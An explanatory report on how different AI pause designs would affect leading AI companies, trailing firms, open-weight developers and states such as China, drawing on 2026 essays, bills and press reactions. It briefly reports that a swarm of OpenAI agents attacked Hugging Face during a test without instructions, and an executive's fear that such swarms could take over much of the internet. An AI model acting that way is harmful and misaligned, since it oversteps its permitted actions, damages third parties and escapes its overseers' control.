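# Who gains from an AI pause: effects on leading companies, trailing states and regulators

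## What a pause would freeze, and what has been proposed

An AI pause is a temporary halt to some part of frontier AI development, meaning work on models at or near the highest general capability reached so far. A pause imposed by law or treaty is called a moratorium. Advocates want time to test these models, secure them and learn to control them. But companies and states would enter a pause from different positions, so a rule that starts on the same day for everyone can leave some of them better placed than before. Who gains from a pause is a separate question from whether it would make AI safer, and it became a practical one in 2026, when the heads of leading AI companies began to call for slower progress.

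Who gains from an AI pause depends on what the pause forbids. Suppose Company A has the best model on the market, and Company B has fewer chips but expects to match that model in three months. That gap is realistic, since Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, describes American laboratories as usually a few months apart, according to Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera*. If the pause forbids all large training runs, B cannot finish the run it needs to catch up, and A sells the best model for as long as the pause lasts. If it only forbids going beyond A's present model, B can finish its run and draw level. If it only forbids public release, A keeps improving its model in private, and B can only guess by how much.

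### Four designs

A capability ceiling forbids anyone to exceed a set level of capability, but developers below it may keep training until they reach it. Measurement is difficult because a regulator has to judge how capable a model will be before the company finishes training it.

A training ban forbids new training runs above a certain amount of computation but leaves existing models in use. Lawmakers set the limit as a number of arithmetic operations, such as 10²⁶. Operations are easier to measure than capabilities, but a company with efficient methods gets a stronger model from the same number of operations than a company with wasteful ones.

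A speed limit lets everyone keep improving, but more slowly, for instance by making companies wait between model generations. Most of the 2026 proposals call this kind of slowing "pacing".

Under a release hold, a company stops public release but continues development internally. Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan* reports that Elon Musk suggested something similar in September 2026, saying that research was unlikely to slow but companies could keep new capabilities from the public. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* does not count release holds as pacing, because capabilities grow as fast as before. It distinguishes them from limits on a company's inputs and methods.

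### What the leader holds on the first day

Besides its best model, a leading company has chips, data, paying users, unpublished methods, and staff who know how to use all of these. The table covers each pause design in its basic form, without extra clauses such as a cap on chip purchases.

| What the leader holds | Capability ceiling | Training ban | Speed limit | Release hold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
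| Best model | Stops at the ceiling | Stops, apart from improvements small enough to stay under the compute line | Improves more slowly | Improves in private; the public version stands still |
| Chips | Keep growing | Keep growing; many move from training to serving customers | Keep growing | Keep growing |
| Data | Keep growing | Keep growing | Keep growing | Keep growing, without feedback from users of the held model |
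| Users and revenue | Keep growing on existing models | Keep growing on existing models | Keep growing | Keep growing on models already released |
| Unpublished methods | Keep growing, above all methods for making models cheaper | Grow in small experiments; nobody can try them at full scale | Grow more slowly where AI does the research | Grow at full pace, with less for outsiders to copy |
| Staff | Stay, and can move to products or safety | Stay, and can move to products or safety | Stay | Stay |

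Only the item in the top row stops under any of the four designs. Most of the leader's advantages keep growing under all of them unless a clause prevents it. The follower's chips, data and revenue grow too, but from a smaller base, and B's customers will be choosing between its older model and A's better one.

Anthropic provided a small real example in late 2026, when it postponed pretraining of its next model (the long first stage of training, in which a model acquires most of its general ability) by at least six weeks, from November to January. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, a sceptical post on a personal blog, compares that delay with the company's release dates, which were 22 September for Claude Opus 5.5 and 9 November for Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2. Some newer models were delayed until better safeguards against misuse were ready. Of the items in the table, though, revenue kept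 growing while only part of model development stopped.

Diario TI reports that Anthropic moved dozens of technical employees to alignment, security, monitoring and safeguards, with more than 100 to follow, some of them leaders of its capabilities work. The company also found and fixed more than 18,000 internal security problems. The reassigned staff can move back when the pause ends. The technology analyst Ben Thompson writes in *Frontier Overhangs* (2026) that pacing may be sincere, but that it would also be strategically useful for frontier laboratories to have time to reduce the "overhangs" that model advancement causes.

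Some designs would deliberately push resources in that direction. Fist, Khan and colleagues, in *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, propose thresholds for when automated AI research becomes dangerous. Past a threshold, government would give companies incentives to shift resources away from the riskiest research and towards making automation safer or spreading the benefits of existing AI faster. Spreading those benefits partly means selling more existing AI, and the leader has the best model to sell. Fist and colleagues recognise this hazard. They say, among other tests, that any such policy should not systematically disadvantage the more cautious laboratories or create a regulatory apparatus open to misuse, for instance by concentrating power in a small set of companies.

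### Who has to stop

The same pause design has different effects depending on who must follow it. A company that pauses alone slows only its own models. Before its stock market listing, Anthropic warned investors in its prospectus that safety measures "could slow our capability gains relative to competitors", as Tech Trenches notes. Such a pause is also hard for outsiders to check. Nobody outside Anthropic saw the original November date, and the company alone decides when the security work is good enough for training to begin.

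Companies could agree among themselves to slow down, so that none has to fear its rivals racing ahead. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* describes how everyone may be safer if all the labs slow down together, but a lab that slows down alone risks losing. OpenAI's plan, which its leaders Sam Altman and Greg Brockman published within hours of Amodei's second essay on the subject, relies on standards that companies agree on and gives government no specific role, according to Diario TI. Such an agreement would not slow developers that stay outside it.

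A single state can bind every company under its jurisdiction, even unwilling ones, but none outside it. It can also restrict particular models instead of the whole industry. In the summer of 2026, US export controls made Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 unavailable for several weeks, and OpenAI had to delay the full rollout of GPT-5.6 and split it into restricted tiers (Nolan, 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*). Few published rules governed these government holds.

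Only a treaty could bind the leading companies of several states at once. It is also the only one of the four arrangements in which a trailing state takes part in negotiating the terms, but it is the hardest to reach and verify.

### A gain compared with what?

People who argue about who gains from a pause often measure gains against different baselines, either today's ranking or the ranking that continued racing would have produced.

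Suppose company A scores 100 on an index of AI capability today and company B scores 90. Without a pause, A's models do more and more of its research. This is recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems do the work of building better AI systems, and in this example it favours the company with the better model. After a year of racing, A scores 150 and B 120, a gap of 30. Under a speed limit, A would reach only 125 and B 105, a gap of 20. A's lead would then be twice what it is today, but a third smaller than it would have been after a year of racing. B would be further behind than it is now, but closer to A than it would have been without the limit.

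Racing does not necessarily favour the leader. Suppose A leads B by 10 points, and B would have closed the gap to 2 within the year. A training ban that holds the gap at 10 changes nothing compared with today, but it leaves A 8 points further ahead than racing would have. Anyone can check today's ranking, at least roughly, but the racing baseline is a forecast, so honest people with different forecasts will disagree about who gained from the pause even when they agree on every number measured after it.

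One executive has used both baselines. Amodei (2026) wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that a coordinated strategy would buy time for safety work "without sacrificing commercial advantage or the United States' lead in AI", which most naturally means that the leaders would keep what they now hold. A month later, defending Anthropic's decision to hold back its Mythos model from February to June, he wrote on X that the company had probably given up "a significant chunk of a several-month model lead", as quoted by Tech Trenches. He was measuring that loss against the lead an immediate release would have brought.

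### From the 2023 letter to the 2026 statement

The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on catastrophic risks from technology, published the open letter *Pause Giant AI Experiments* in March 2023. It asked all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months, and it asked governments to impose a moratorium if the laboratories would not stop voluntarily. This would have set a capability ceiling at the leader's own level, so OpenAI could not have trained a more powerful model, while a rival with a weaker one could have kept training until it matched GPT-4. Smaller developers needed no exemption because the pause would not have affected laboratories well below the ceiling. The letter had no legal force, and the pause did not happen.

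Amodei thinks a pause made little sense in 2023 because nobody could say what they would do with the extra months. In his view, the models of that time could not act coherently in the world or deceive anyone to much effect, so alignment researchers had little to study. He now believes researchers could learn enough from current models that an extra year or two would greatly reduce the risk.

By July 2026, employees of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and other frontier developers had issued *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a statement calling on the US government to support an international effort to build the technical and governance tools for pacing automated AI research, so that the option exists if the world needs it. The statement is not binding and does not ask any company to slow down now. One published copy lists 1,171 signatories, and Nolan counts more than 1,200. They include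 Amodei and Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist. Axios reports that Altman told reporters OpenAI had helped to shape the wording. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, who had talked to many of the signatories, told Nolan that they did not want a pause.

### Amodei's two essays

Amodei went further on 12 September 2026, arguing in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that companies must slow the rate at which they improve capabilities. He said this did not mean halting training or technical progress. His first reason was that AI had been speeding up its own development since about the summer. His second was that a swarm of OpenAI's agents had attacked the AI platform Hugging Face during a test in July, without instructions to do so. He feared that a stronger swarm with the same disposition could take over much of the internet within 6 to 12 months.

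His plan has three steps, which need not come strictly in order:

1. Each frontier company gives outside evaluators continuous access like an employee's, so that they can check its training and safety practices and report incidents. Anthropic committed itself to this at once, and Altman said OpenAI would do the same.
2. Frontier companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of "unchecked AI progress". Some of this coordination is legally difficult and needs government support.
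3. The United States and other democracies seek an agreement with authoritarian governments, as far as they can verify compliance.

Amodei wanted voluntary standards and also a law that would bind unwilling companies. He wrote that the most effective method was "regulation that targets all US frontier AI companies", a passage that The American Conservative's *Dario Amodei’s AI Cartel* quotes in order to attack it. The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development* reproduces his argument that, because laws take time, companies should set standards together in the meantime. Alongside the slowdown, he backed barriers against one group of trailing developers: restrictions on chips for China, stronger protection against the theft of models, and measures against unauthorised distillation, the training of one model on the outputs of a stronger one.

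*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), published on 30 November, calls stopping or pausing AI "both infeasible and undesirable" and then sets out five principles for legislation. Three concern supervision. Companies would assess the risks of a new frontier model before training it or using it internally, not just before selling it. Government agencies or licensed third parties would test the models and could block a release, a training run or internal use. Every frontier company would be required to have embedded evaluators.

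The fourth principle is the speed limit. A company that trains a significantly more capable model would have to wait, perhaps 60 to 90 days at first, before using it to help build later frontier models. Safety work would be exempt, and an agency could lengthen the wait. Amodei compares the rule to a "control rod that limits the speed of the AI automation loop" (Gupta, *Anthropic CEO calls for AI ‘speed limits’, delays next frontier model*). With a 90-day wait, a company that produces such a model every six months would do half of its AI-assisted research with the older model. The wait alone would not stop the company from selling the new model.

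For a follower, much depends on which model a new one must be "significantly more capable" than. If regulators compare it with the same company's previous model, B waits each time it catches up a step. If they compare it with the best model anywhere, B waits only when it takes the lead. Anthropic's voluntary version lasts only 14 days and applies after the company trains a model that advances the frontier. Amodei concedes that this is much less than he wants the law to require.

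Under the fifth principle, an agency would set capability thresholds and the safety and security a developer must show at each. It would block the training or deployment of models that cross a threshold without meeting the requirements. Amodei prefers this to caps on computing power. Diario TI notes that he proposes no values for the thresholds. Until somebody does, it is impossible to tell how long a threshold would hold any company back.

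He also wants federal law to set a minimum that states may exceed, and companies to remain liable for harm even when they have complied with the rules. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, agrees on both points but considers Anthropic's idea of good safety practice "woefully inadequate". Representative Greg Casar and Senator Bernie Sanders go further, with a bill that would permanently outlaw "superintelligent" AI, according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn*. The bill would be a ban rather than a pause, because it is a limit on capability set by one country with no end date.

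### Who would be exempt

According to Diario TI's account of the second essay, the law Amodei proposes would apply to frontier companies and not to smaller ones. Amodei himself writes, a little more loosely, that the regulation Anthropic has supported "applies entirely or disproportionately to frontier companies", and that the present proposal is no exception. Hot Air's *Anthropic's Dario Amodei* (2026), a hostile column, quotes that line and disputes it. A draft bill that Anthropic circulated in Congress defined frontier models as those trained with more than 10²⁵ operations, but Hot Air estimates that today's leading models take about 10²⁷, a hundred times the threshold.

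The investor David Sacks made the same complaint in October, saying the draft would eventually take in most of Silicon Valley, according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026). A threshold fixed in operations covers more companies every year as computing gets cheaper. A rival House bill, the FRONTIER Act, sets its threshold ten times higher, at 10²⁶, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). Anthropic's number may also change. *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the company said in October it would revise the draft, though the pressure came from safety advocates who thought the bill would make a dangerous model harder to stop.

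All of these lines separate large developers from small ones, so the leader and a large company that trails it fall on the same side. Diario TI's account of the five principles lists no lighter terms for a frontier company that is behind. Company B, three months behind A and training at nearly the same scale, would come under the same law on the same day.

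## The case that a pause locks in the leading companies

Companies in B's position began objecting within a week of Amodei's September essay. They argue that a pause would turn a lead of a few months into a lasting one.

David Bellamy made the argument most directly in NPR's *How an 'AI freeze' could make big AI companies bigger* (September 2026). In an industry-wide freeze, he said, "whoever has the strongest model today is going to dominate the market share". Bellamy is a research scientist at the Institute of Foundation Models, which develops open-source AI tools with backing from the United Arab Emirates. He estimates that its model is about six months behind the best from OpenAI and Anthropic, and he thinks a fixed gap would be especially hard to compete against while those companies were preparing to go public.

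Nick Frosst, co-founder of the Toronto start-up Cohere, told NPR that "a blanket, privately coordinated slowdown is not a neutral safety policy". In his view, it would lock in the few laboratories that already have the most compute, capital and distribution. The San Francisco company Perplexity said people should be sceptical whenever a company asks for regulation that protects its own market position. Alvaro Bedoya, a Federal Trade Commission commissioner under President Biden, said that once powerful incumbents lock up a market, rivals can no longer compete on product or quality and either sell themselves to the incumbent or go out of business.

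European companies were blunter. The French developer Mistral, which publishes the weights of many of its models, said that "some incumbents are using this moment to consolidate their market position" (Loeve, Howcroft and Ersen, 2026, *Europe’s AI firms, playing catch-up, challenge US calls for slowdown*). Its chief executive, Arthur Mensch, answered Amodei with "Don't pace" (TecnoAndroid, *Mistral, Mensch respinge l’appello a rallentare di Amodei*). He told CNBC that the American safety debate was a cover for his rivals' "negligence" and that Mistral would not slow down (Constantin, 2026, *A cover for the negligence*). In October he warned that two or three companies could end up controlling a technology that produces much of the world's economic growth (ABC Color, 2026, *Mistral AI alerta de riesgo de concentración en IA*).

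Clément Delangue, who runs Hugging Face, the platform where many developers share open models, also said it was time to accelerate. But Loeve and colleagues note that he endorsed Amodei's proposal for independent evaluators inside AI companies.

Opponents of the 2023 pause letter relied more on other arguments than on lock-in. In *Time to push back on AI pessimism*, Andrew Ng, a machine-learning researcher and educator, called the letter's premises about harm sensationalistic and a pause unworkable. Fast Company Middle East's *POV*, an opinion piece from the same weeks, raised the concern that a "timeout" could weaken the author's country. The lock-in argument was weaker in 2023 because the pause proposed in the letter would have let everyone behind GPT-4 catch up with it.

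Everyone quoted here, except perhaps Bedoya, has a commercial interest in the answer, as do the executives they criticise. Examining how lock-in would work is therefore more useful than weighing their motives.

### No better product to sell

A trailing company usually wins customers by offering a better or cheaper model. During a training ban, it cannot train a better one.

How much the follower loses from a ban is less obvious. Suppose Bellamy's institute scores 90 on some capability index and the leader scores 100, and each gains 10 points every six months. After a year of racing, they score 110 and 120. After a year-long ban, they still score 90 and 100. The institute is six months behind in both cases, so in this example the ban hasn't widened the gap. But the institute has lost the chance to gain on the leader, through a new method or because the leader's next training run goes badly.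 Bellamy's argument is therefore stronger the more often followers leap ahead.

Mensch says Mistral's new model, Mistral Large 4, took a fraction of the computation some competitors used and still beats some of the leading Chinese models on certain tests, according to ABC Color. This is the company's own claim about selected tests. If the claim is right, a ban on large training runs would stop the kind of company that might surprise the leaders. But a rule that let everyone train up to the same number of operations would help Mistral, since an efficient developer gets more out of each operation.

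Siegler (2026), in *Pushing or Pacing or Pulling Back From the AI Frontier?*, compared the mood of August 2026 to a caution flag in Formula 1, when the drivers line up behind a safety car and "no overtaking is allowed". In a real race, the field closes up behind the safety car, so the leader keeps first place but loses most of the lead. A capability ceiling at the leader's level would let rivals catch up in much the same way. A training ban would be more like stopping every car where it was on the track.

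Bellamy also assumes that customers want the strongest model. Maya Mikhailov, who runs Savvi AI, says most business customers "aren't even using the state-of-the-art models to begin with" (PYMNTS's *Experts Say Potential Frontier AI Slowdown Won’t Slow Adoption*). If so, a six-month-old model is good enough for most of them, and a follower can sell to them during a pause. But the same article cites an index from the payments company Ramp in which the top 1% of businesses account for the vast majority of the model companies' enterprise revenue. If those few customers insist on the best model, the leader would keep most of the revenue even if most customers were willing to switch. The article does not break down which models they buy.

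### Customers who settle

A business that builds on an AI model writes software around it, tests the results, trains its staff and puts the supplier through a security review. Switching suppliers means repeating much of this work. When a better model appears every few months, customers have a regular reason to reconsider their choice. A pause removes that reason, and the supplier with the best model at the start can spend the whole period signing long contracts.

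Mensch told a French commission of inquiry that the French army should not let Anthropic's Mythos scan its code, according to The Decoder's *Mistral CEO Arthur Mensch warns France*. He argued that doing so would create a dependency that is nearly impossible to reverse. The example is extreme, he was not talking about a pause, and he would like to sell to such customers himself. Still, an army that had rebuilt its security work around one supplier's model would have good reason not to rebuild it around another's.

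Some customers can leave easily, though. The German search engine Ecosia stopped using Mistral's models after deciding that they did not meet its needs. Its chief executive said that moving to Chinese models halved its costs and improved overall performance (DCNews' *CEO-ul unei companii AI avertizează*). In this case, easy switching hurt a challenger. A search engine can often change models by sending its requests to another provider and checking the answers, which is far easier than replacing a system that has access to military code. Customer lock-in would probably be worst where AI agents work inside a customer's systems for months, and mild where the model only answers questions.

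### Money for the day the pause ends

A training ban does not stop a company from raising money or ordering chips. Anthropic raised $81.3 billion when it listed on Nasdaq on 19 November 2026, eleven days before Amodei announced the delay to its next model, according to UA.News' *A six-week pause and a “cap” on superintelligence* (2026). Mistral's recent funding round, which Mensch says will pay for more computing capacity, brought in €3 billion, less than a twentieth of what Anthropic raised.

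Neither company raised its money because of a pause, but a pause changes how they can use it. Training a frontier model costs billions of dollars, and Mikhailov argues that laboratories earn more by selling what they already have. During a ban, the leader could put the savings into data centres, then start its next run on a much larger cluster the day the ban ended. It could also continue smaller experiments, as Anthropic did during its own delay. UA.News reports that Amodei expects these to make up for part of the lost time.

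The follower saves on training too, and the leader gives up whatever its next model would have earned. It is hard to say how these effects balance. Anthropic's shares rose about 7% on the morning the delay became news, but Tech Trenches points out that index funds had to buy the stock that same day, so the rise is poor evidence that investors expected a pause to be profitable. The chip advantage is easier to predict because it follows from the difference in funds. Only a limit on buying or using chips would remove it.

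### Costs that do not shrink with the company

Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026) paraphrases Brivael Le Pogam, co-founder of the AI video start-up Argil, as arguing that regulating laboratories that can afford large legal teams lets them write the rules and "close the club behind them".

Amodei's *Policy on the AI Exponential* (June 2026) proposes requirements for developers above a compute threshold. A qualified third party would test their models for four dangers: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that could speed up the other three. Companies developing advanced models would also have to protect their weights to a high standard, hire people to regularly attack their own systems, and report serious incidents promptly.

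Much of the work of compliance costs about the same whether a model has a thousand customers or a hundred million. Suppose, for illustration, that it costs $20 million a year. That is 0.04% of revenue for a company with $50 billion in revenue and 4% for one with $500 million. For a company with $50 million, it is 40%, which would probably put it out of business. The same delay also hurts a start-up more. A large company can sell its older models while it waits for a test result, but a start-up with one model has nothing else to sell.

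### Developers who publish their weights

Rules about release create a further problem for open-weight developers. Anyone can download their models, so they earn money from services such as hosting, support and adapting models for particular customers. Under a release hold, closed and open-weight developers can both keep using their new models internally, but open-weight developers cannot gain the outside users and contributors that publishing was meant to attract.

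Two items on Amodei's June list are a poor fit for open-weight models. One is the requirement to protect an advanced model's weights from theft, which makes little sense if the developer intends to give them away. The other is the government's power to block or reverse a release. A company that runs a model on its own servers can take it offline, but nobody can recall weights that thousands of people have copied. A regulator would therefore have to be more certain before allowing an open release than a closed one, and would probably take longer to decide. There may be good safety reasons for that caution, but it would still leave the open developer further behind.

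Ben Brooks, head of public policy at the German developer Black Forest Labs, warned that using "arbitrary thresholds" to keep newcomers behind the big laboratories would discourage open development near the frontier (Loeve and colleagues). In summer 2026, Microsoft, Palantir and Nvidia were among the companies that signed a letter asking policymakers not to restrict open-weight models or stifle competition, according to TVN24's *Już nie USA, tu jest nowy lider*. All three are large companies, and Nvidia gains from having many developers because it sells chips to whoever trains or runs models.

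TVN24 reports that after OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face's systems in July, Hugging Face used Nvidia's version of a Chinese open model to contain the attack. If rules had blocked that model's release, Hugging Face would have needed another tool, perhaps one from a company that could refuse access.

Amodei says good rules can leave room for open-weight models while addressing their particular risks. He also supports government testing of these models as they approach the frontier. This approach protects the developers furthest behind, but it does little to address Brooks's complaint, which is about models at or near the frontier.

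### Exemptions for smaller companies

Amodei had answered much of this in August 2026, before his September essay, in a reply to the investor Gavin Baker on X. He called it a "false choice" to say that society must either concentrate AI in a few hands through regulation or distribute it widely without regulation. He argued that fair institutions can spread power, much as formal courts protect vulnerable people better than mob justice does. He said Anthropic tries to propose rules that slow frontier companies and help their smaller competitors. His version of pacing would limit "the very best models while not constraining those who are catching up".

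His examples were laws that apply only to companies above a minimum size. He said California's SB 53, a transparency law that Anthropic supported, has a $500 million threshold, and that Anthropic had objected to the lower threshold in SB 1047, an earlier California bill. Illinois's SB 315, which Anthropic also helped to pass, has a revenue threshold of $500 million. Amodei says these transparency laws are meant to make developers disclose their safety procedures and tests and report critical incidents.

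A start-up with $300 million in revenue is below Illinois's $500 million threshold for large developers, so the fixed costs worked out above fall only on its bigger rivals. If its revenue grows to $550 million two years later, it has to comply. A compliance bill of $20 million would be 3.6% of its revenue, or two-fifths of the $50 million by which it exceeds the threshold. That might persuade a company at $490 million to put off a deal until January, but a growing company can pay it. For disclosure laws, the exemption answers Le Pogam's objection about lawyers quite well.

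But if a pause used the same $500 million revenue threshold to decide who had to stop training, the start-up could grow until it reached the threshold and would then have to stop, with a weaker model than the companies that crossed it years earlier. It could stay exempt by staying small, but building a frontier model takes that revenue, or investors who expect it. The exemption would therefore let the start-up survive but not challenge the leader. Revenue is also a poor measure of who is at the frontier. A state-backed laboratory that gives its models away could train a very powerful one and stay below the threshold, while a company with large sales of other software could cross it with a mediocre model.

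A compute threshold tracks the models more closely, but its effect depends heavily on where lawmakers set it. The threshold in Anthropic's draft bill is about a hundredth of the compute that Hot Air estimates today's leading models take, so a challenger could exceed it with a fiftieth of the leader's compute. Bellamy's institute might well be covered while still six months behind, and a pause tied to that threshold would then stop it too. Raising the threshold a hundredfold would let the institute train at almost the leader's scale, but it would also cover far fewer companies.

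Amodei's preferred version avoids most of this because its limits depend on capability, so a company that is catching up would face none until it reached the level of the best models. Frosst's objection does not obviously apply to such a rule, since he was attacking a "blanket" and "privately coordinated" slowdown, and a law that exempts followers is neither. Mensch's objection applies at least in part, because Mistral wants to compete with the American leaders and would lose its exemption when it caught up with them. Under a speed limit, it could still pass them and then face the same restrictions as any other leader, whereas a ceiling would only let it draw level with companies that have more customers and more chips.

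Even companies well below the line may not have enough chips to make use of their exemption. Amodei himself says AI tends to concentrate power for reasons unrelated to regulation, because capability grows with computing power and few companies can afford enough of it. He adds that open weights only shift some of that power towards whoever has the most chips. His argument also weakens the claim that a pause would cause the concentration.

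How much the followers would lose from a pause therefore depends on how well they would have done without one. Alberto Romero, who writes the newsletter The Algorithmic Bridge, thinks two American companies dominate the frontier and that the others will struggle to catch up. If he is right, Mistral and Bellamy's institute would lose little from a pause. Delangue expects a much more competitive race. He told CNBC in August that he would not be surprised if Chinese companies, which already lead in open models, came to dominate the most advanced models by the end of 2026 or 2027. In that case, a training ban in 2026 would protect the American leaders from rivals about to overtake them.

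## The case that a pause locks in the leading states

Mistral and Cohere fear that a pause would keep them behind. In September 2026 the Chinese government and its newspapers made much the same complaint on behalf of their country.

### Beijing's answer to Amodei

Amodei published *We Must Pace the Frontier* on a Saturday, and by Sunday the state-run newspaper Global Times had called it a "Cold War playbook" for AI (KPBS, *Beijing hits back at Anthropic CEO's call to curb China's AI development*, 2026). According to NDTV, the newspaper's editorial said Amodei's true agenda was to curb China through "technological barriers and regulatory monopolies" and exclude it from global AI governance.

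The two ministries that replied on Monday took different tones. Foreign Ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun said that "fearmongering, confrontation and vicious competition" would only disrupt AI governance (ETV Bharat's *Beijing Hits Back At Anthropic CEO's Call To Curb China's AI Development* (2026)). The Commerce Ministry took the essay as more evidence that Washington wants "technological hegemony". Stan (2026) points out in *Beijing calls Amodei's AI slowdown plan a Cold War script* that the ministry was treating a chief executive's personal blog post as White House policy. Amodei wanted both chip controls and a slowdown, but Washington had only the chip controls, and President Trump rejected the slowdown that same weekend.

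China Daily, another state newspaper, focused on who would write the rules. Altman and Musk had backed Amodei, and the paper compared their proposed coordination to "a club whose membership rules have been drafted before the guest list is announced" (The Straits Times' *Chinese state media dismisses 'self-serving' AI slowdown call*). It accused the three men of wanting to slow China's advance, win favourable policy at home and keep investors interested in American AI, according to Tom's Hardware's *Chinese state media counters Anthropic's call to put brakes on AI development*.

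Xin Qiang, who studies the United States at Fudan University, came closest to stating the lock-in argument. He told the Global Times that nobody should use AI governance to "lock in existing technological advantages" or to hold other countries back (Chen (2026), in *US AI race mind-set, fearmongering over China risk fragmenting global governance*).

All of these critics are officials, state newspapers or academics whom a state newspaper chose to interview, so their agreement proves little. Lian Jye Su, an analyst at the research company Omdia, is outside that group but gave the Guardian a similar account of Beijing's thinking. He said the government regards AI as a core capability of national sovereignty, does not want to risk its progress in narrowing the gap, and sees the calls for a slowdown as an attempt to cement America's advantage (enikos.gr's *Κίνα*).

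### A slowdown with chip controls attached

Beijing is suspicious mainly because Amodei wanted chip restrictions and measures against distillation alongside the slowdown. Stan reports that the restrictions would also cover chipmaking equipment, and that Amodei urged Washington to act against chip smuggling and Chinese companies' remote use of data centres abroad.

In a letter of 27 July, he had explained how these measures fit together. China makes few advanced chips of its own, he wrote, so it cannot build stronger models than America's without American chips. But distillation takes far less computation than training a model from scratch, so Chinese companies can use it to partly get around the controls and build much better models than their chips would normally allow (*Anthropic propõe restrição à venda de chips à China* (2026)).

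A hypothetical example shows how much the combination matters. Suppose American models score 100 on a capability index, Chinese models score 90, and both gain 20 points a year, so China is six months behind. The United States then adopts a speed limit that halves its models' rate of improvement.

- If China keeps its old rate, both score 110 after a year, and China has caught up.
- If chip controls and a crackdown on distillation also halve China's rate, the scores are 110 and 100. The gap is still 10 points, but China now needs a year to make them up instead of six months.
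- If those measures cut China's rate to a quarter, the scores are 110 and 95, and the gap has grown.

In this example, the slowdown by itself helps China, and the controls produce the lock-in. The real effect of copying could be large. ChinaTalk estimates that China is about six or seven months behind the United States and would be 13 or 14 months behind if it could not follow American work closely. The estimated effect covers more than distillation, and no crackdown could stop all of it, because Chinese companies also learn from published research and from methods that American laboratories have already proved.

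China's position in chips is much weaker than its position in models. According to a forecast cited by Anthropic, Huawei, China's main supplier of AI chips, will reach only 4% of Nvidia's total computing capacity in 2026 and 2% in 2027 (The Decoder's *Anthropic frames AI competition with China as a now or never moment*). Anthropic is not a neutral source, because it uses the forecast to argue for controls. If the forecast is roughly right, though, China would fall further behind the US in chips during a training ban, even if neither country trained a better model.

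American supporters of controls have said openly that they want to preserve their country's lead over China. Speaking for Anthropic before a Senate committee, Chhabra (2025) called chips and chipmaking tools the most significant factor within American control that could let China close the gap. An Anthropic paper on where the rivalry might stand in 2028 described America's task as largely a decision "not to make it easier for the CCP [Chinese Communist Party] to catch up" and discussed locking in a lead of 12 to 24 months. *Anthropic CEO's China AI Curbs Draw Criticism as 'Hostile' and 'Groundless'* (2026), the Russian state outlet Sputnik's version of a Global Times report, quotes Amodei on widening America's lead over the next three to five years. Xiang Ligang, a Chinese technology commentator, therefore had some grounds for telling the Global Times that Amodei accepted the need for cooperation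 while openly seeking to widen the gap.

But Chinese companies already compete under America's controls, which predate the proposal for a slowdown and would continue without one. Only the third step of Amodei's plan would limit Chinese developers, and until it took effect China could keep training at full speed with whatever chips it had. A Chinese official who cared only about the size of the gap should therefore prefer the controls with an American slowdown to the controls alone.

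The difficulty comes at the third step, the agreement with authoritarian governments, because China would accept a new limit while remaining under US controls on compute. ETV Bharat reports that Lizzi Lee of the Asia Society Policy Institute asked what cooperation on frontier safety would look like if the United States also restricts China's access to frontier compute. In the example, China would give up its chance to catch up at 110 and get only a safer race in return.

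In *How to Make an AI Deal With China* (2026), Salib and Simon Goldstein accept that China will not sign a pacing deal that leaves it permanently in second place. They want the United States to be prepared to use what they call "the threat of throttling" to encourage a mutual deal. The threat would work by making it worse for China to stay out, so it might get China to sign without answering the complaint that the terms are unfair.

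A lasting second place would also worry China's generals, whatever its effect on Chinese companies. Bauschard (2026), in *The Race to What?*, asks how China would react if the United States obtained the overwhelming advantage Amodei wants. Lee says each government wants to stop the other from establishing a technological chokepoint over it. A government with that aim could reject terms it considered commercially tolerable because it could not be sure how the leader would use its advantage.

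### China's own warnings

Beijing acknowledges the risk of losing control of AI. On 14 September, the day its ministries attacked Amodei, China published the third edition of its AI safety governance framework, which an official standards body drafted under the internet regulator's guidance. According to The Straits Times, the framework says that AI is showing a tendency towards "recursive self-improvement", which was Amodei's first reason for slowing down, and that the possibility of technology outrunning human control "demands attention and vigilance". It also covers the risks from autonomous agents and from the use of powerful models in cyberattacks.

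According to enikos.gr, Gabriel Wagner of the Beijing-based consultancy Concordia told the Guardian that Amodei and the Chinese government have more in common on this than people might assume. A week later, China Daily's opinion piece *AI needs a steering wheel more than it needs brakes* (2026) described the industry's call for pacing as a rare display of unity and said the question was how to develop and govern AI effectively.

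The framework calls for attention and vigilance, which is far short of limiting the pace of AI development. It is evidence that Chinese regulators take the risk seriously, so their fairness complaint is harder to dismiss as an excuse for ignoring safety. But it provides no evidence that China would slow down if offered fairer terms, and a government that expects to catch up within a year or two has a reason to wait before agreeing to anything.

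In June 2026 the People's Daily, the Communist Party's newspaper, warned against an "AI Iron Curtain" and criticised an "oil mindset" that treats data and computing as scarce resources to hoard. But Reuters had just reported that Beijing was itself considering limits on overseas access to China's most advanced models (The Straits Times' *Chinese newspaper People's Daily warns against 'Iron Curtain' in world AI*). Countries with no frontier model of their own have the most to lose from such limits.

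### States behind both powers

The United Nations Security Council held its first meeting devoted to safety risks from increasingly capable AI systems on 23 September 2026. France convened the meeting, and the French foreign minister, Jean-Noël Barrot, called for an international framework to regulate AI. Ed Miliband, the British foreign secretary, said governments could not leave public protection to technology companies, and promised to put AI at the centre of Britain's G20 presidency in 2027 (Hürriyet Daily News, *AI chiefs press UN for global safety rules*, 2026).

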